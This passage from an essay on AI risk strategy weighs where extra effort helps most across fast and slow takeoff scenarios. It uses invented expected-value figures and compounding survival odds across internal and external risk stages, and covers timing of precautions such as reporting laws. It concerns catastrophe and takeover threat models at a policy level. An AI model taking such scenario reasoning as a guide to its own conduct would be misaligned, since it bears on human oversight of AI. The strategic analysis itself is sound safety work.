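### Where extra effort does the most good

Even if most of the risk is internal, it doesn't follow that the next researcher or the next million dollars should go there. What matters is leverage, meaning how much risk the extra effort would remove. For each kind of takeoff, this can be written as

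expected benefit = chance of that takeoff × reduction in risk if it happens

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff. A security expert who already works with AI companies could reduce risk by 10 units in a fast takeoff and 3 units in a slow one. Preparing for a fast takeoff then has an expected benefit of 3 units, against 2.1 for a slow one. A foundation with a large budget and few staff might manage 2 units in a fast takeoff and 8 in a slow one, because it needs years to find good projects and train people. Its expected benefits are 0.6 and 5.6. The expert and the foundation should make different choices even if they agree completely about takeoff. (These numbers are also invented.)

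One argument for concentrating on fast takeoff and internal risk is that few other people would have time to help, so one person's early contribution would matter more. Precautions inside AI companies also require changes at only a handful of organizations, while resilience requires changes at thousands.

A danger can be so severe that extra effort hardly reduces it. If Yudkowsky is right that even ten more years wouldn't be enough to align superintelligence, a safety researcher who joined an AI company a few months before takeoff would probably achieve very little, and slowing development would be worth more. A slow takeoff gives people time to learn which precautions work.

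The benefit of preventing one catastrophe depends on whether another follows. In the earlier example, the internal stage has a 20% chance of catastrophe and the external stage that follows has a 30% chance, so the world has a 56% chance of getting through both. Halving the internal risk raises this to 63%, and halving the external risk raises it to 68%. Halving both raises it to 76.5%, slightly more than the 75% from adding the separate gains, because a safer external stage helps only if the world survives the internal one, which is now more likely.

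Timing is a reason to start with some of the internal precautions. If AI can replace human AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, a reporting law that takes effect in 2029 will be too late. If they are wrong, the law will still be useful, and people can move their effort elsewhere. But some external precautions also have to start before we know whether the forecast is right. For example, a hospital that wants to be able to work without AI in 2035 has to keep training staff to do so.
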